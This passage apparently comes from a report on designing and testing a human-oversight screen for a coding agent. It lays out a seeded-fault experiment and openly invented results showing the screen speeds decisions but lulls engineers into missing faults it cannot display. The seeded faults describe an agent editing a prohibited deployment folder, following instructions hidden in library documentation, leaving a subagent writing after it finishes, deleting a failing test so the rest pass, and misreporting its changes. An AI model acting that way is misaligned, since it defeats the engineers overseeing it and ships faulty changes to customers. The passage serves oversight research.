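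The chain of thought is better left off the first screen, although it is easy to read. Seeing a model's full reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers, and here it could give the engineer a plausible reason for the edits before she notices that the user prohibited them. It is more useful once she has a specific question, such as what the agent read just before step 400.

AI-written summaries stay in the second layer because they can present the agent's point of view as an independent finding. The hundreds of routine file reads also go there because they would push the five writes off the screen.

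Participants in the vehicle experiments usually didn't choose the fuller display, so operators may miss information that is hidden by default. Anything that contradicts the agent's account therefore has to stay on the first screen, even if it takes up space. If the agent's closing message is "I only changed the billing code", that screen should already show the count of files in the deployment folder.

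Missing information is a more difficult case. If the subagent's trace is unavailable or the last measurement is two minutes old, the first screen should show this, because an engineer is unlikely to open a second layer to look for a gap she doesn't know about.

### A test with seeded faults

Article 14 doesn't explain how a company would prove that its overseers can detect an anomaly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses this problem. The retailer could test this directly by planting faults and counting how many the engineers find.

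Fifty engineers each handle eight alerts, four with the new screen and four with a plain searchable log. Half the runs on each display contain a seeded fault. Nobody sees the same run twice, and the researchers vary which display comes first and which runs appear on each. The runs play back in an isolated copy of the system, with new steps arriving as the engineer reads. The engineer has ten minutes to decide whether to let the agent continue, correct it or stop it.

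Both groups have the same buttons for holding the release and pausing the agent. Otherwise, a team couldn't tell whether the new screen helped people understand the agent or only gave them a faster way to stop it. Engineers using the plain log can also compare folders themselves, as they could in a real incident.

The five seeded faults should include some that the screen wasn't built to show:

| Seeded fault | Does a field on the first screen reveal it? |
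|---|---|
| Compaction drops the user's prohibition, and the agent edits the deployment folder | Yes |
| Text hidden in a library's documentation tells the agent to edit that folder | Yes, though not the cause |
| A subagent keeps writing there after the main agent has finished | Yes |
| The agent changes how the billing code handles refunds | No |
| The agent deletes a failing test so that the rest pass | No |

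The healthy runs should look suspicious enough to set off an alert. Without runs like these, an engineer could get a perfect score by stopping every agent. In one healthy run, tests fail halfway through a change and pass later. In another, the agent edits the deployment folder because the user gave permission at step 380.

The team would record the following:

- Decision: whether the engineer stopped or corrected a faulty run, and whether she did the same to a healthy one (a false alarm).
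- Diagnosis: her one-sentence account of the cause, which two people grade without knowing which display she used.
- Time: minutes until she first held the release or paused the agent, and minutes until her final decision. If she runs out of time, the run counts as one she let continue.
- Confidence: a rating from 1 to 7, given before she learns whether she was right.

Everyone should practise with the new screen before the test. Students in the vehicle experiments gained nothing from a more transparent display during their first 50 missions, so testing beginners could lead a team to reject a screen that works well once people know it. Too much practice could cause the opposite error, because engineers who practise a great deal for a test may do better than they would in an incident six months later.

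If engineers do better with the new screen, this comparison won't show whether the layout or the measurements it includes helped. Adding a third display that shows the same measurements as ordinary lines in the plain log would separate the two effects, but it would require more engineers.

### Invented results: faster and worse

Suppose the test produces these results, with 100 faulty runs and 100 healthy ones for each display:

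| Measure | Plain log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a decision | 7.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Correct cause named, of 100 faulty runs | 46 | 52 |
| Healthy runs stopped or corrected, of 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Faulty runs stopped or corrected, of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Average confidence when letting a faulty run continue | 3.4 | 5.2 |

A team could easily present this as a success. Engineers decide three minutes sooner, name the right cause more often and interrupt fewer healthy agents. Overall accuracy is the same, because both displays lead to 150 correct decisions out of 200. Their ability to tell faulty runs from healthy ones hasn't changed either:

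Plain log: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.37

New screen: d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.37

The engineers' bias has changed, with c rising from −0.16 to 0.16. A "yes" here means intervening, so engineers with the new screen are more willing to let an agent continue.

Half the runs in the test are faulty, which is unlikely in practice. If one alert in ten is real, then out of 100 alerts, engineers with the plain log would let two faulty runs continue and interrupt 27 healthy ones. With the new screen, they would let three faulty runs continue and interrupt 18 healthy ones. The new screen would save the retailer five hours of engineers' time and nine needless interruptions, but one more faulty change would reach its billing software. If that change charges thousands of customers the wrong amount, the new screen is worse than the plain log.

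The three minutes saved on each alert also don't prevent any more damage if the engineers with the plain log nearly always decide before the release.

The difference between the plain log and the new screen grows if confidence ratings decide which runs get a second review. Suppose a second engineer reviews every run that the first let continue with a confidence of 4 or less, and catches half of the faults in those runs. With the plain log, 16 of the 20 missed faults were rated that low, so the reviewer catches eight and 12 remain. With the new screen, only eight of the 30 were rated that low, so the reviewer catches four and 26 remain. The gap grows from ten missed faults to 14, and the new screen's total is now more than twice the plain log's.

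To find out what went wrong, the team can split the faulty runs by whether the first screen had a field that revealed the fault:

| Faulty runs stopped or corrected | Plain log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| A field reveals the fault | 48 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| No field reveals it | 32 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

The screen works very well for the faults its designers had in mind. For other faults, its readings all look normal, and engineers take that as a sign that the agent is fine. With the plain log, they had no such reassurance and kept looking. The test would have shown only the improvement if the screen had been able to reveal every seeded fault.

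The overall ten-point drop in faults caught could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points if the judgements are treated as independent. Detecting a drop of that size reliably would take roughly 290 faulty runs for each display. The gap of 80% against about 33% for faults that no field reveals is far too large to be chance, and it is enough reason not to adopt the screen yet.

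The team could add the line "Not checked: whether the billing code is correct", with a list of any tests the agent changed or deleted. It would then need to test the screen again with new faults. Someone who didn't design the screen should choose them, because the designers will tend to plant faults they have already thought of.
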